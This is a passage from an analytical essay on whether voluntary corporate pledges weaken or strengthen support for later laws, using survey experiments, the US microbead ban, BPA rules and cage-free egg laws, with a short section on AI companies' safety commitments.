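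Another Swiss study tested whether people treat their own green investments as a substitute for regulation. Shortly before a referendum on a climate law, Kölbel, Ramelli and Vasileva (2023) offered some of their 2,051 participants the chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund. The offer did not weaken support for the law and, if anything, slightly increased it. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), measured support by voting intentions and by political donations, which cost money, unlike survey ratings. A repeat of the experiment in the United Kingdom gave similar results. This is only indirect evidence about pledges, because an investor's own choice differs from a company's promise.

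### How the findings can all be true

Most of these results are compatible if people care about how much a law would add to what companies have already pledged. Suppose a voter thinks that banning an insecticide would do 10 units of good and cost 7, so she favours the ban. The whole industry then promises to give up the most harmful uses, which achieves 6 of the 10 units at a cost of 2. A ban would now add only 4 units of good at a further cost of 5, so she now opposes it.

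If just one firm with a tenth of the market makes the same promise, it achieves only 0.6 units. A ban would add another 9.4, so the voter still wants one. She may want it more than before, because she could conclude from the firm's example that a ban would cost 5 units instead of 7.

This would explain why a hypothetical pledge by every company reduced support while real announcements by Coca-Cola and Walmart did not. It is also a reason the strictness of the law could matter. A law that required only what the industry had already promised would cost the companies little. It would be useful because it held them to their promise and bound any firm that entered the market later. Voters who trusted the pledge might not care whether such a law passed, but those who distrusted it would have good reason to want it.

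Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the pledge, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice. That difference may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. One of the three neonicotinoid rules that Kim and colleagues tested was a full ban, and support for regulation overall still rose after people read about Walmart. Breadth seems to matter more than the strictness of the law.

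Nobody seems to have tested how a pledge by the whole industry affects support for a later bill that merely codifies it. This case matters most to campaigners who hope for a law. Congress faced nearly this situation with microbeads in 2015.

The example can't explain why Kim and colleagues found almost no effect from a pledge by a whole industry. Their experiment was more recent and they registered it in advance, so the effect on the general public is probably much nearer to zero than to 10 points. But they did not repeat the tests on activists and officials, so the larger falls in support among those groups have been neither confirmed nor refuted. A law may depend more on those groups than on the average voter.

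### How legislators respond to a boycott

A campaign could also make a law less likely to pass by reducing what legislators gain from it. Politicians like to take credit for popular changes, so if voters credit a boycott for higher wages, a legislator has less reason to spend time on a wage bill.

Druckman and Valdes (2018), in *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, tested this idea in the summer of 2016. They wrote to 7,338 email addresses of state legislators in 48 states, leaving out New York and California because both had already passed laws to raise the minimum wage. They received 663 responses (9 per cent), though about 109 respondents stopped before answering the main questions. Nearly three-quarters said they were the legislator, and the others were staff.

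Each respondent read one of three randomly assigned versions of a fictional email from a constituent who wanted the state to raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour.

- In the control version, the constituent mentioned a group trying to raise the minimum wage but no particular tactic.
- In the lobbying version, a group called Fight for $15 was urging people to contact their state representatives.
- In the boycott version, the same group was urging people to boycott local businesses that paid less than $15. The constituent planned to join in, but also asked the legislator for help.

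The boycott did reduce the credit that legislators expected from voters. After the boycott email, an average respondent had a 0.73 probability of saying that voters would give the legislature at least a fair amount of credit for a higher minimum wage, compared with 0.89 after the lobbying email. The probability of saying the same about interest groups was higher after the boycott email (0.73) than after the lobbying email (0.54).

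The effect on legislation was less clear. The probability that a legislator was at least somewhat likely to sponsor a bill was 0.15 after the boycott email and 0.20 after the lobbying email. Even if the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12 per cent of the time. Both emails made sponsorship more likely than the control email did, although the evidence is weaker for the boycott email. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators who expect wages to rise anyway may want to control the details.

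This means that the boycott did not make legislators less interested in the subject. It may have influenced them less than lobbying would have, which matters to a campaign with the resources for only one of the two. The difference was clearer on other questions. The lobbying email made legislators more willing to shift their position towards a higher minimum wage, while the boycott email had no clear effect. The probability that a legislator was at least somewhat likely to reply was 0.66 after the boycott email and 0.79 after the lobbying email.

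Expecting less credit probably does not explain why legislators hold back. If it did, those who expect the least credit should also be the least willing to act, but Druckman and Valdes found almost no correlation between expected credit and willingness to act. They think it more likely that some legislators believe the market is already dealing with the problem.

The difference between the parties fits that explanation. The probability that a Republican would be very unlikely to sponsor a bill was 0.80 after the boycott email, compared with 0.52 after the lobbying email. The probability that a Democrat would be at least somewhat likely to sponsor a bill was 0.52 after the boycott email, compared with 0.44 after the lobbying email. But Druckman and Valdes had not predicted this split, and the minimum wage divides the parties more than many issues do. A boycott might have a different effect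 on a less partisan issue.

This Republican reaction is compatible with Dana and Nadler's finding that companies' announcements can increase support for a law, particularly among conservatives. A company that announces a change appears to endorse it, whereas a boycott attacks companies that have refused. No business in the invented email had yet given in, so the experiment only tested reactions to a campaign in progress. Legislators might respond quite differently to a bill that the largest employers in their state had already accepted. The boycott email also said that action against businesses was the most effective way to bring about change, which may have irritated some legislators.

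### Whether anyone notices the pledge

Everyone in an experiment reads about the pledge, but most people in ordinary life never hear of it. Caputo (2023) surveyed American egg consumers and found that 56 per cent did not know whether their grocery store had promised to go cage-free, and only 19 per cent believed it had.

Suppose a pledge lowers support for a law by 10 points among people who know about it and has no effect on anyone else. If 19 per cent know, average support falls by about 2 points. A drop this small could matter in a close referendum, but it is unlikely to explain why a legislature ignores an issue for years.

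Officials and active campaigners are much more likely than the public to know what an industry has promised. Australia's environment officials followed the microbead phase-out closely because they had arranged it. If pledges prevent laws by changing opinions, they probably do so mainly through a few well-informed people. The 20-point fall among Audubon affiliates is therefore more worrying for campaigners than the fall among the public, because a law may never reach the agenda if the people who would have lobbied for it move on to other issues.

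Consumers' opinions of cage-free pledges are easier to establish than the pledges' effect on support for a law. Faunalytics (2019), a research group that works with animal advocates, analysed social media responses to restaurants' cage-free announcements. Most commenters supported the move, according to Sentient Media's *Going Cage-Free*. But commenters are more outspoken than the general public, and large, visible companies attracted most of the comments. Someone who approves of McDonald's giving up caged eggs could think either that a law should now follow or that one is no longer needed.

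Caputo's survey also found strong stated support for retailers' pledges, but this did not extend to a ban. Tonsor and Staples report in *Executive Summary of Challenges Associated with the Transition to Cage Free Eggs* that consumers preferred subsidies for the transition or compulsory labels to laws restricting how producers house their hens. Among housing laws, they preferred a minimum cage size to a ban on conventional cages. These preferences are weak evidence that pledges had satisfied people, because most consumers did not know about their own store's pledge. They may have disliked bans all along, perhaps because they expected to pay more for eggs.

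### What is known about AI companies

No experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety commitments change support for a law. The closest is a survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

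On average, people slightly preferred government control to company control. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, and the gap between government and company control was about a quarter as large. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government control. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

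Participants also rated each proposal separately, and even those that left firms in charge scored above the midpoint of the scale on average. Many people who want regulation of AI would therefore accept some forms of self-regulation, which gives companies a chance to satisfy them without a law. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell participants what any company had promised or whether it had kept its promises, so the survey cannot show whether a pledge would change their minds.

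A more direct test would vary how many developers had made a commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 16 companies that signed one set of commitments in 2023. The experiments with officials suggest that the response could depend heavily on whether any leading developer stayed out. The test would also need to compare a law that codifies the commitments with a stricter one, and include both officials and voters.

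AI safety pledges could also increase demand for a law by drawing attention to the danger, even while they reassure people that someone is dealing with it. Kim and colleagues point out that voluntary action can change how serious people think a problem is. A company that promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities is also telling the public that its models might have them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it.

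## Why firms that have changed may ask for a law

A company that has kept its pledge may want a law it would once have fought. It has paid to change, so competitors that have not can undercut it, and a law that makes everyone change removes their advantage. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) cites a classic 1983 paper in which Salop and Scheffman mention regulation as one way to do it.

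Suppose a tube of face scrub costs $1.00 to make with plastic beads and $1.20 with ground walnut shells. One company has switched to walnut shells and its rivals have not.

| Situation | Price shops pay | Converted company, per tube | Rivals, per tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $1.25 | 5 cents profit | 25 cents profit |
| No law, and rivals cut their price | $1.15 | 5 cents loss | 15 cents profit |
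| Ban on selling scrubs with plastic beads | $1.35 | 15 cents profit | 15 cents profit |

Once the ban takes effect, nobody can supply a scrub for less than $1.20, so the price rises. The table assumes it rises by half of the rivals' extra cost. Compared with the top row, the converted company makes 10 cents more per tube and its rivals make 10 cents less. A ban on local manufacture alone would help the company much less, because imports could still undercut it.

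The company would also have lost 10 cents a tube if the ban had come before it switched. Because it kept its pledge, it is now likely to support a ban rather than oppose one. But it would earn even more, 25 cents, by going back to plastic while that is legal. It has reason to ask for a ban only if going back is difficult, perhaps because it has replaced its machinery or because campaigners would resume their boycott. Campaigners who hope for business support therefore need to keep enforcing a pledge after they have won it.

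Egg producers have backed state laws on cages, companies have defended Europe's deforestation rules, and some AI developers have asked for regulation, though not always for this reason.

### When the argument fails

A law that helps the converted company costs its rivals money, so they will fight it. If the company sells 30 million tubes a year and its rivals sell 70 million, the ban is worth $3 million a year to the company and costs the rivals $7 million. The rivals can outspend the company, and they may control the trade association. If the market shares were reversed, the sums would be too. A bill that needs the whole industry's consent will probably fail until most of the industry has changed.

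But Malhotra and colleagues found that officials lose interest in a strict law as more companies join a pledge. A law may therefore be most likely to pass when most of an industry has changed but a visible part has not.

A company that made a pledge and never carried it out is in the same position as its rivals. Its scrub still costs $1.00 to make, and a ban would add 10 cents a tube. It may praise the bill in public, but it would benefit from a late deadline or a generous exemption.

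Some companies that have changed prefer to be the only ones. If enough shoppers will pay an extra 30 cents for the only plastic-free brand, the company that makes it earns 35 cents a tube without a law. A ban makes every brand plastic-free, so the premium disappears and the company earns 15 cents a tube. Companies are more likely to want a law when customers can't easily see the difference, as with an ingredient or a production method.

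### What early change tells a government

A firm that changes early also gives officials information about cost. In Denicolò's model, two firms know whether a cleaner technology is cheap or expensive, but the government doesn't. The government wants to require the technology only if it is cheap, and at first it is too pessimistic about the cost to do so. One firm would be better at using the technology than the other.

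1. The more efficient firm decides whether to adopt the technology voluntarily.
2. The government sees what the firm has done, revises its estimate of the cost and decides whether to require the technology.
3. The two firms compete, with or without the new rule.

The efficient firm can't persuade the government just by announcing that the technology is cheap. It would make the same announcement if the technology were expensive, because it would still gain from a law that hurts its rival more. Denicolò calls this cheap talk. Adopting the technology is more convincing because it costs the firm more when the technology is expensive.

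In one of the paper's numerical examples, each firm's profit is 100 when both use the dirty technology. If the clean technology is expensive, the efficient firm's profit drops to 56 while it is the only one using it. Under a law, its profit rises to 127 and the rival's falls to 14. The efficient firm gives up 44 now to gain 27 later, which pays only if the period after the law is worth at least 1.65 times the period before it. If the clean technology is cheap, the efficient firm loses nothing by adopting it early, and its profit rises to 156 under the law.

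When the future matters less than that, only a firm with a cheap technology adopts it, and the government can safely regulate. When the future matters more, some firms adopt an expensive technology in the hope of a law. For example, the government might initially put the chance that the technology is cheap at 20 per cent and be willing to regulate above 50 per cent. In the outcome Denicolò finds more reasonable, a firm with an expensive technology adopts it a quarter of the time. Out of 100 cases, 20 firms adopt a cheap technology and 20 adopt an expensive one, so adoption raises the government's estimate only to 50 per cent. The government sometimes regulates on that basis, and in half of those cases the law costs more than it is worth.

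This gives a way to tell the two kinds of pledge apart. A firm that changes to forestall a law would prefer no law, while one that changes to bring about a law will lobby for it. Denicolò's examples are Arco and DuPont. Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its standards on it, although the industry association strongly opposed the new rules. DuPont held patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and it broke with other makers of the gases to lobby for tighter limits on them.

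These are two selected cases, and Denicolò accepts that the conditions for such behaviour are restrictive. Both companies had also invested in a product they could sell, which is more than most pledges involve. The model implies that officials learn very little from a promise to change in five years until the new product is in the shops. Even then, they learn only what the change cost a company that was good at it, and slower companies may find it much more expensive.

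### Microbeads and the wish for a single rule

A company that sells nationwide may want a national law even if it has no rivals to burden. When states set different definitions and dates, it must make several versions of a product or meet the strictest rule everywhere. A weak national law that overrides state laws would solve this problem just as well as a strong one. If no state is likely to act, the company doesn't have this reason to want a national law.

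The American microbead ban is a test of both motives. The first company pledges came in 2012 and 2013, and Illinois passed the first state ban in June 2014. The Rose Sheet's *Illinois Bans Plastic Microbeads In Personal-Care, OTC Drug Products* reports that the law gave companies until the end of 2017 to stop making products with microbeads and until the end of 2018 to stop selling them. Companies, officials and environmental groups had negotiated the bill together, and both chambers passed it unanimously.

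The Illinois law, as published by the state's General Assembly, defines a microbead as a "non-biodegradable" particle. This loophole meant companies could replace one plastic with another that they called biodegradable. Strifling, in *The Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015*, found that most state bans had a similar exemption and left "biodegradable" undefined. Molly Flanagan of the Alliance for the Great Lakes told Congress that no national or international standard existed for how plastics break down in open water.

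Companies helped this version to spread. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Examining Microbeads in Cosmetic Products* (2016), the record of a May 2015 hearing, John Hurson of the Personal Care Products Council said that the trade body had taken the Illinois law to an association of state governments, which recommended it as a model for other states. The council also spoke in favour of individual state bills, including one in Oregon, where Ross (2015), in *Statement of the Personal Care Products Council*, supported a ban on manufacture and sale. Johnson & Johnson, which was phasing out microbeads by 2017, went further and asked a Colorado legislator to introduce a ban. Strifling suggests that the company may have worried about competitors who kept using the cheaper plastic.

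In October 2015 California passed a ban with no exemption for biodegradable plastic, which ended any hope that all the states would adopt the Illinois version. Congress passed the federal act two months later, also without the exemption. Strifling notes that some commentators thought the California law made the federal act more acceptable and even served as its model.

| | Company pledges | Illinois law, 2014 | Federal act, 2015 |
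|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that made one | Companies making or selling in Illinois | Companies making for or shipping to the national market |
| Plastics covered | Varied | Only non-biodegradable plastic | All solid plastic |
| End of manufacture | Varied (2017 for Johnson & Johnson) | End of 2017 | 1 July 2017 |
| End of sale or shipment | Varied | End of 2018 | 1 July 2018 |

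The trade body got much of what Hurson had requested in May. Congress defined a microbead in the act instead of leaving the definition to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), let companies ship products for a year after they had to stop making them, and gave non-prescription medicines such as acne creams an extra year. U.S. Congress' *Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015* (2015) also forbids states to keep any rule on these products that differs from the federal one. But Citeline's *Microbead Bill Passes Congress Without Biodegradable Plastic Exemption* reports that the act appeared to rule out beads made of PHA, a biodegradable plastic that manufacturers had wanted to use.

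The record offers better evidence that firms wanted a single rule than that they wanted to raise rivals' costs. Joseph Pitts, who chaired the hearing, asked what a federal ban would add when the largest companies were already giving up microbeads. Hurson replied that it would cover states without a law and make dates and definitions consistent. He did not mention undercutting by rivals. Dan Wyant, Michigan's environment director, came closer to that argument when he said that a federal law would deal with companies that were not phasing microbeads out. However, Hurson spoke for 600 companies of all sizes, so he was unlikely to say that some of them wanted to burden the others.

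Whatever the companies' motives, few opponents were left. Pallone, the bill's sponsor, said it passed easily because "there was a lot of support, and there wasn't much opposition." Some states did weaken their bills to win support. Linda Greenstein, who co-wrote New Jersey's law, told the hearing that its penalties had fallen from up to $10,000 to $500 and that legislators had removed private citizens' right to sue. The governor had asked for both changes, and for more time for the industry.

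### BPA in baby bottles

Bisphenol A, or BPA, is a chemical used to make polycarbonate, the hard, clear plastic once common in baby bottles. Health campaigners objected to it because it can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In March 2009, under pressure from state attorneys general, the six largest makers of baby bottles in the United States agreed to stop using BPA. Several states then banned it from bottles.

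In October 2011 the American Chemistry Council, whose members include producers of BPA, asked the FDA to withdraw its approval of polycarbonate in baby bottles and spill-proof cups on the grounds that manufacturers had abandoned this use. The council argued that a federal rule would end parents' confusion about what the bottles contained. The FDA granted the request in July 2012 and stressed that it was not making a finding about safety.

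Raising rivals' costs doesn't explain the council's petition, because the council had no converted bottle business to protect from cheaper rivals. Its members had already lost the market they gave up, and they kept larger ones, such as the linings of food cans. The rule also took away an issue on which states had been passing laws. A petition like this can help prevent wider regulation by writing a narrower change into law.

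Campaigners' allies could use the same procedure. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, petitioned the FDA over BPA in infant formula packaging, a use that manufacturers had also abandoned, and the agency withdrew its approval in July 2013. In each case companies had to abandon the use first, so the procedure could not end one that they still wanted.

### Whether such laws only ratify the market

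Critics say laws like these merely ratify what companies have already done. That describes the BPA rule well but the microbead act less well, because the act ruled out a substitute that companies had wanted to use and set earlier dates than any state law then in force.

The usual argument for a law after companies have made pledges is that it also binds newcomers, importers and companies that never pledged, and stops those that did from going back. According to Flanagan, the microbead pledges had different deadlines or none, and did not consistently say what would replace the plastic. Suppose that pledges have removed 90 of the 100 tonnes of plastic that an industry used each year. A ban removes the last 10. If a third of the converted production would have returned to plastic once campaigners moved on, the ban also prevents the use of another 30 tonnes. Nobody can observe that saving, because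 the plastic is never used, so the law looks less useful than it is.

A law that stops firms from going back to an old ingredient matters more when they have more to gain by doing so. Parents were looking for bottles without BPA, so bottle makers had little to gain by returning to it. Few shoppers can tell what is in a face scrub, and plastic beads were cheap, so the microbead ban probably prevented more backsliding than the BPA ban did.

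A law that binds newcomers can also harm customers. In another of Denicolò's examples, a law makes it unprofitable for a competitor to enter the market. The existing firm's own costs rise, but it earns 72 per cent more than it would have with competition, because its customers pay higher prices.

A more serious complaint is that companies agree only to narrow laws. Dauvergne estimates that removing microbeads from rinse-off products would cut the flow of microplastics into the oceans by only 1 to 2 per cent, and reports that firms created loopholes, missed deadlines and limited the reforms. Strifling replies that a broader bill, such as one restricting plastic bags, would probably never have reached a vote. Morath (2026) suggests the act could be a model for laws on other microplastics. That seems most plausible where substitutes are as cheap as walnut shells and companies have already begun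 to use them.

The federal act left states free to regulate products other than rinse-off cosmetics. California's legislature passed a bill covering plastic glitter, cleaning products and leave-on cosmetics. According to JD Supra's *Beyond Microbeads*, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because it might also have banned biodegradable or natural alternatives.

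## How cage-free pledges and state egg laws followed one another

The first important cage-free egg law came years before most company pledges, although campaigners often cite cage-free eggs as a case of pledges leading to laws. In November 2008 California voters approved Proposition 2, which required farms to give hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves enough room to lie down, stand up, turn around and fully extend their limbs. On egg farms, it was aimed mainly at battery cages, which are bare wire cages that give each hen less than half a square foot of space.

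*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) dates the first national cage-free pledges to 2005, when Whole Foods and two smaller grocery chains promised to buy only cage-free eggs. Animal welfare groups began campaigning for Proposition 2 in the same year.

Proposition 2 did not name a type of housing, and some farmers complied by installing "enriched" cages, which are larger and contain perches and nests. It also let farms in other states keep selling Californians eggs from battery cages. In 2010 the legislature required all eggs sold in the state to meet the same standard from 1 January 2015, which protected Californian farmers from cheaper competitors.

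### The national hen law that failed

In July 2011 United Egg Producers, the trade association for most American egg farms, agreed with its main opponent in the fight over cages, the Humane Society of the United States, to ask Congress for a national standard. The standard would have given farmers well over a decade to replace battery cages with enriched ones that gave each hen nearly twice the space. It would also have required cartons to state how the hens were housed. As part of the deal, the Humane Society dropped its plans for ballot measures in Washington and Oregon.

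Egg farmers wanted one national rule instead of a growing number of state ones. The Humane Society wanted a law that would cover states such as Iowa, the largest egg producer, where it had little hope of winning a state law.

Members of Congress introduced the bill in 2012 and again in 2013. Pork and beef producers fought it, fearing that a federal rule on housing hens would lead to rules on housing pigs and cattle. Congress left it out of the 2014 farm bill, and the two sides behind it let their agreement lapse. The egg industry's support was not enough to overcome this opposition, whereas the microbead ban had passed easily because few people opposed it.

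The failure freed the Humane Society to go back to companies and voters, and to ask for more than enriched cages.

### The pledges of 2015 and after

The catering firms Sodexo and Aramark promised in 2012 and 2013 to buy cage-free eggs in the shell, but not the liquid egg that large kitchens use. In early 2015 both extended their pledges to all eggs by 2020, and their competitor Compass promised the same for its American business by 2019. McDonald's, Walmart, Kroger and many others followed. In December 2015 Costco gave in after protests, newspaper advertisements, shareholder pressure and undercover footage from its suppliers. Mendez and Peacock report that companies made most of the American pledges between 2015 and 2017, when campaigners were also most active.

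Bird flu probably helped. An outbreak from December 2014 to June 2015 killed more than 50 million American chickens and turkeys. The price of ordinary eggs rose towards that of cage-free ones, and farmers who had to replace their flocks could consider replacing the housing too.

New laws followed in Massachusetts, where voters approved Question 3 in 2016 with 77 per cent of the vote, and in California, where voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. Both laws banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, including hens in enriched cages, regardless of where the farm was. Five state legislatures and one state agency then adopted similar rules.

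| State | How it adopted the rule | When the cage-free requirement was due to start |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Ballot measure, 2016 | 2022 |
| California | Ballot measure, 2018 | 31 December 2021 |
| Washington | Statute, 2019 | January 2024 |
| Oregon | Statute, 2019 | January 2024 |
| Michigan | Statute, 2019 | December 2024 |
| Colorado | Statute, 2020 | January 2025 |
| Nevada | Statute, 2021 | January 2024 |
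| Arizona | Agency rule, 2022 | January 2025 |

### What moved the legislatures

In 2009, while the Humane Society was preparing a ballot measure, Michigan's legislators passed a compromise that gave egg farms ten years to give up cages. As the deadline approached in 2019, producers supported a new law that postponed it five years, to the end of 2024, and banned the sale of caged eggs from other states. The ban protected producers from cheaper eggs, and the new date suited their customers, since many large food companies had promised to be cage-free by 2025.

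In Colorado, the threat of a ballot measure was more immediate because campaigners were preparing one for 2020. Egg producers negotiated a bill with them instead. Negotiating gave the producers a say in the timetable and an exemption for small flocks, which they could not expect from a measure that campaigners wrote alone.

Arizona's largest egg company, Hickman's, made a similar calculation and backed a cage-free bill in 2021 to avoid a ballot measure with earlier deadlines. The legislature did not pass the bill, so the state's Department of Agriculture adopted the requirement as a regulation the next year. The deal satisfied both the company and the campaigners.

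Washington and Oregon had also passed weaker hen laws in 2011 while campaigners were preparing ballot measures there. Producers in both states supported the stricter laws of 2019. By then some of their customers had made cage-free pledges, a large neighbouring state had just voted to ban caged eggs, and producers had good reason to expect another ballot campaign if they refused. Each of these gave them a reason to support a law, so the motives are hard to separate.

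A hypothetical example shows how pledges and ballot measures could work together. Suppose a state's farms keep 1 million hens and converting them costs $35 a bird, the middle of the range that Mendez and Peacock cite. Campaigners propose a ballot measure that has a 75 per cent chance of passing and would take effect in three years. The farms can spend $2 million opposing it or accept a statute that takes effect in five years. The table gives the expected cost in today's money, discounting future spending by 8 per cent a year.

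| | Fight the ballot measure | Accept the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have made no pledges | $22.8 million | $23.8 million |
| Pledges already require farms to convert 60 per cent of hens | $10.3 million | $9.5 million |

Without pledges, the farms do better to fight a law. Once pledges are in place, a law adds only the last 40 per cent of the conversion, so fighting it is no longer worth the cost. If nobody were threatening a ballot measure, the farms could avoid that extra expense by doing nothing, with or without pledges. They would then want a law only if protection from cheaper competitors were worth more to them than the cost of converting the rest.

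### Why these states and not others

The large pledges were national. Walmart and McDonald's made the same promises for their locations in Ohio and Iowa as for those in Oregon, so the pledges cannot explain why only some states passed laws.

Whether a state allows ballot initiatives explains more. All eight states in the table let citizens collect signatures to put a proposed law to a vote, which only 24 of the 50 states allowed at the time. If eight states were picked at random, the chance that all of them would allow it is about 1 in 730. The real chance is higher, because neighbouring states copy one another and the procedure is most common in the West. Even so, pledges alone would not easily explain this pattern.

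Citizens cannot propose laws by petition in Rhode Island or Iowa. Rhode Island banned cages on farms in the state in 2018 but left shops free to sell caged eggs from elsewhere. Iowa has a powerful egg industry, and its legislature responded to the cage-free pledges by working against them. A 2018 law requires grocers in a federal food programme for mothers and young children to keep stocking conventional eggs if they already sell them.

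The threat of a ballot measure is not enough to secure a sales ban either, as Ohio shows. Citizens there can propose laws, and the Humane Society was collecting signatures in 2010. The governor and farm groups persuaded it to stop in return for concessions, including a halt to new battery-cage farms. Ohio, one of the largest egg-producing states, still has no ban on selling caged eggs, so the same tactic achieved less in a state where the industry had more at stake.

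California's votes offer a rough test of whether pledges changed public demand for a law. Proposition 2 won about 63 per cent of the vote in 2008, before the main wave of pledges, and Proposition 12 won about 63 per cent in 2018, after it. The second measure was stricter and the electorate had changed, so the pledges may have had some effect that these figures don't show. But there is no sign that the pledges reduced voters' support for a law, or that a law could not have passed without them. Mendez and Peacock cite earlier research in which people who bought caged eggs would still vote to ban them.

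Campaigns aimed at individual companies explain the pledges better than California's egg law does, so the claim that ballot measures caused both the pledges and the laws also goes too far. The timing gives that claim some support. California's rule on all eggs sold in the state took effect in January 2015, just before the main wave of pledges, and a company that had to change its Californian supply might have decided to do so everywhere. But the rule still allowed enriched cages, which most of the pledges ruled out.

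The pledges most clearly influenced what the later laws required. In 2011 the Humane Society was willing to accept enriched cages in return for a national law. By 2016 large buyers had rejected such cages, so a farmer who installed them risked having no customers, and campaigners had little reason to allow them. Mendez and Peacock give the simpler explanation that campaigners had learned from the loose wording of Proposition 2. Both explanations are probably true, but a lesson about wording does not explain why producers in Michigan and Washington accepted the stricter standard.

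Massachusetts later changed its law to fit the barns the industry had built. Question 3 required 1.5 square feet of floor space per hen, but farms elsewhere were building multi-level barns with one square foot per hen. In December 2021, days before the requirement was due to take effect, legislators allowed one square foot per hen in multi-level barns, with support from egg farmers and animal welfare groups. Without the change, the state might have had an egg shortage.

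The Humane Society led much of the campaigns for both pledges and laws, so some of the apparent link between the two must come from the group's own strength. The evidence best fits the view that ballot measures determined where laws passed, and that pledges made those laws stricter and reduced producers' resistance.

### What pledges and laws did for hens

A law that follows pledges may add little if the pledges have already changed how farms keep hens. Mendez and Peacock's study for the think tank Rethink Priorities is the largest attempt to separate the effects of pledges and laws. It covers 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. For each country and year, it records the share of hens in cage-free housing, the number of cage-free pledges companies had made so far, whether a law against cages was in force, and how many birds had died because of bird flu.

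Countries differ in ways these figures do not measure, such as how much shoppers will pay for better treatment of hens. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that separates changes within a country over time from lasting differences between countries. Changes within a country are better evidence of cause, because the country's permanent features cannot explain them. The model also accounts for trends that affected every country in a given year.

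| | Change within a country over time | Difference between countries |
|---|---|---|
| One more pledge | 0.035 percentage points more hens cage-free | 0.21 points |
| A law against cages | 0.04 points, not statistically significant | 60.88 points |

The estimated effect of one pledge is small, but countries can gain many in a year. Canadian companies made 16 in 2017, which by this estimate moved nearly 147,000 hens out of cages. The highest total for any country in the data was 416 pledges, which at the average rate would amount to about 15 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 4 to 25.

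The pledges might also have been a result of better housing rather than a cause of it. A supermarket may promise cage-free eggs because its suppliers are already converting their barns. To check this, Mendez and Peacock used pressure campaigns, which should affect housing only by leading companies to make pledges. They found no sign that better housing had led to the pledges. The check is less convincing if campaigns also persuade farmers or legislators directly, and the researchers have only "moderate confidence" in their findings.

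The result for laws is much harder to interpret. The study groups bans on battery cages with bans on all cages, because very few countries had banned all cages. The European Union's ban, which took effect in 2012, allowed enriched cages. Farmers could comply without moving any hens into cage-free housing, so one would expect a small effect. The paper also describes the figure of 0.04 inconsistently, in one place as the effect of an extra year under a law and in another as the effect of introducing one.

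The 60.88-point figure compares countries that had a law throughout the period with countries that never had one. Few countries gained or lost a law during that time, and those with long-standing laws probably differed from the others in many ways, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect of passing a law.

The study also doesn't cover the American laws that matter most here, because its data end in 2018, before any of the eight states' cage-free sales requirements took effect. It counts a small restaurant chain's pledge the same as Walmart's, because figures on how many eggs each company buys are rarely available. When they planned the study, both researchers worked for the research arm of The Humane League, which campaigns for such pledges, but they published their method before doing the analysis.

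The study does not measure whether pledges lead to laws. It recommends more research into whether pledges and laws strengthen or weaken each other's effect on hens.

The outcome of the pledges is better evidence of what a law adds. Many American companies had promised to go cage-free by 2025, but somewhat under half of the country's hens were cage-free that year. Kroger had already replaced its promise of 100 per cent by 2025 with a target of about 70 per cent by 2030. Campaigners could criticise the company, but no official could enforce the original deadline. Caputo's survey suggests that most of Kroger's customers probably did not know it had made a promise.

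By contrast, all eggs produced in Michigan have been cage-free since at least 2025, according to Nancy Barr of the state's poultry association (Heslip 2026, *Trump administration's challenge to Michigan cage-free law dismissed*). Barr adds that farmers had known for years that the requirement was coming. Michigan's farms also supplied companies that had made pledges, so the law may not be the only cause of the change. But a pledge gives a farmer reason to convert only as many hens as committed customers will pay for, while the law covers the rest of the market too.

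### Attempts to suspend or overturn the laws

States can also relax their laws under pressure. When bird flu caused another egg shortage in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free requirement for 120 days, and Arizona postponed its own. Nevada legislators had to vote openly for the suspension and set an end date, while Kroger needed no one's consent to change its target.

In July 2025 the US Justice Department sued California, arguing that the state's egg rules raised prices nationwide and conflicted with the federal Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970. That act sets national standards for egg safety and labelling, and limits the extra requirements states may impose. The 2012 hen bill would have added housing standards to the act, which suggests that the bill's supporters did not think the act already covered housing.

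The department brought a similar suit against Michigan. Judge Jane Beckering dismissed it in October 2026 because the federal government lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case (Arney, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg law*). She wrote that the act "does not regulate how states may legislate", but she did not decide whether Michigan's requirements conflict with the act.

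The California case is still pending. Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss it but let the state appeal immediately on standing. If the appeals court agrees with Judge Beckering on that question, the suit could end without a ruling on the rules themselves.

Arizona's rule had a different weakness, which was that it came from an agency without a vote in the legislature. A Tucson restaurant owner challenged it, and Arizona Talks' *Eggs with a side of separation of powers* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over which of the two should make such a law. *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Judge Scott Blaney struck the rule down on 2 November 2026 and rejected the agriculture department's claim to broad authority. The agreement between the egg company and the campaigners could not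 replace a vote by the legislature.

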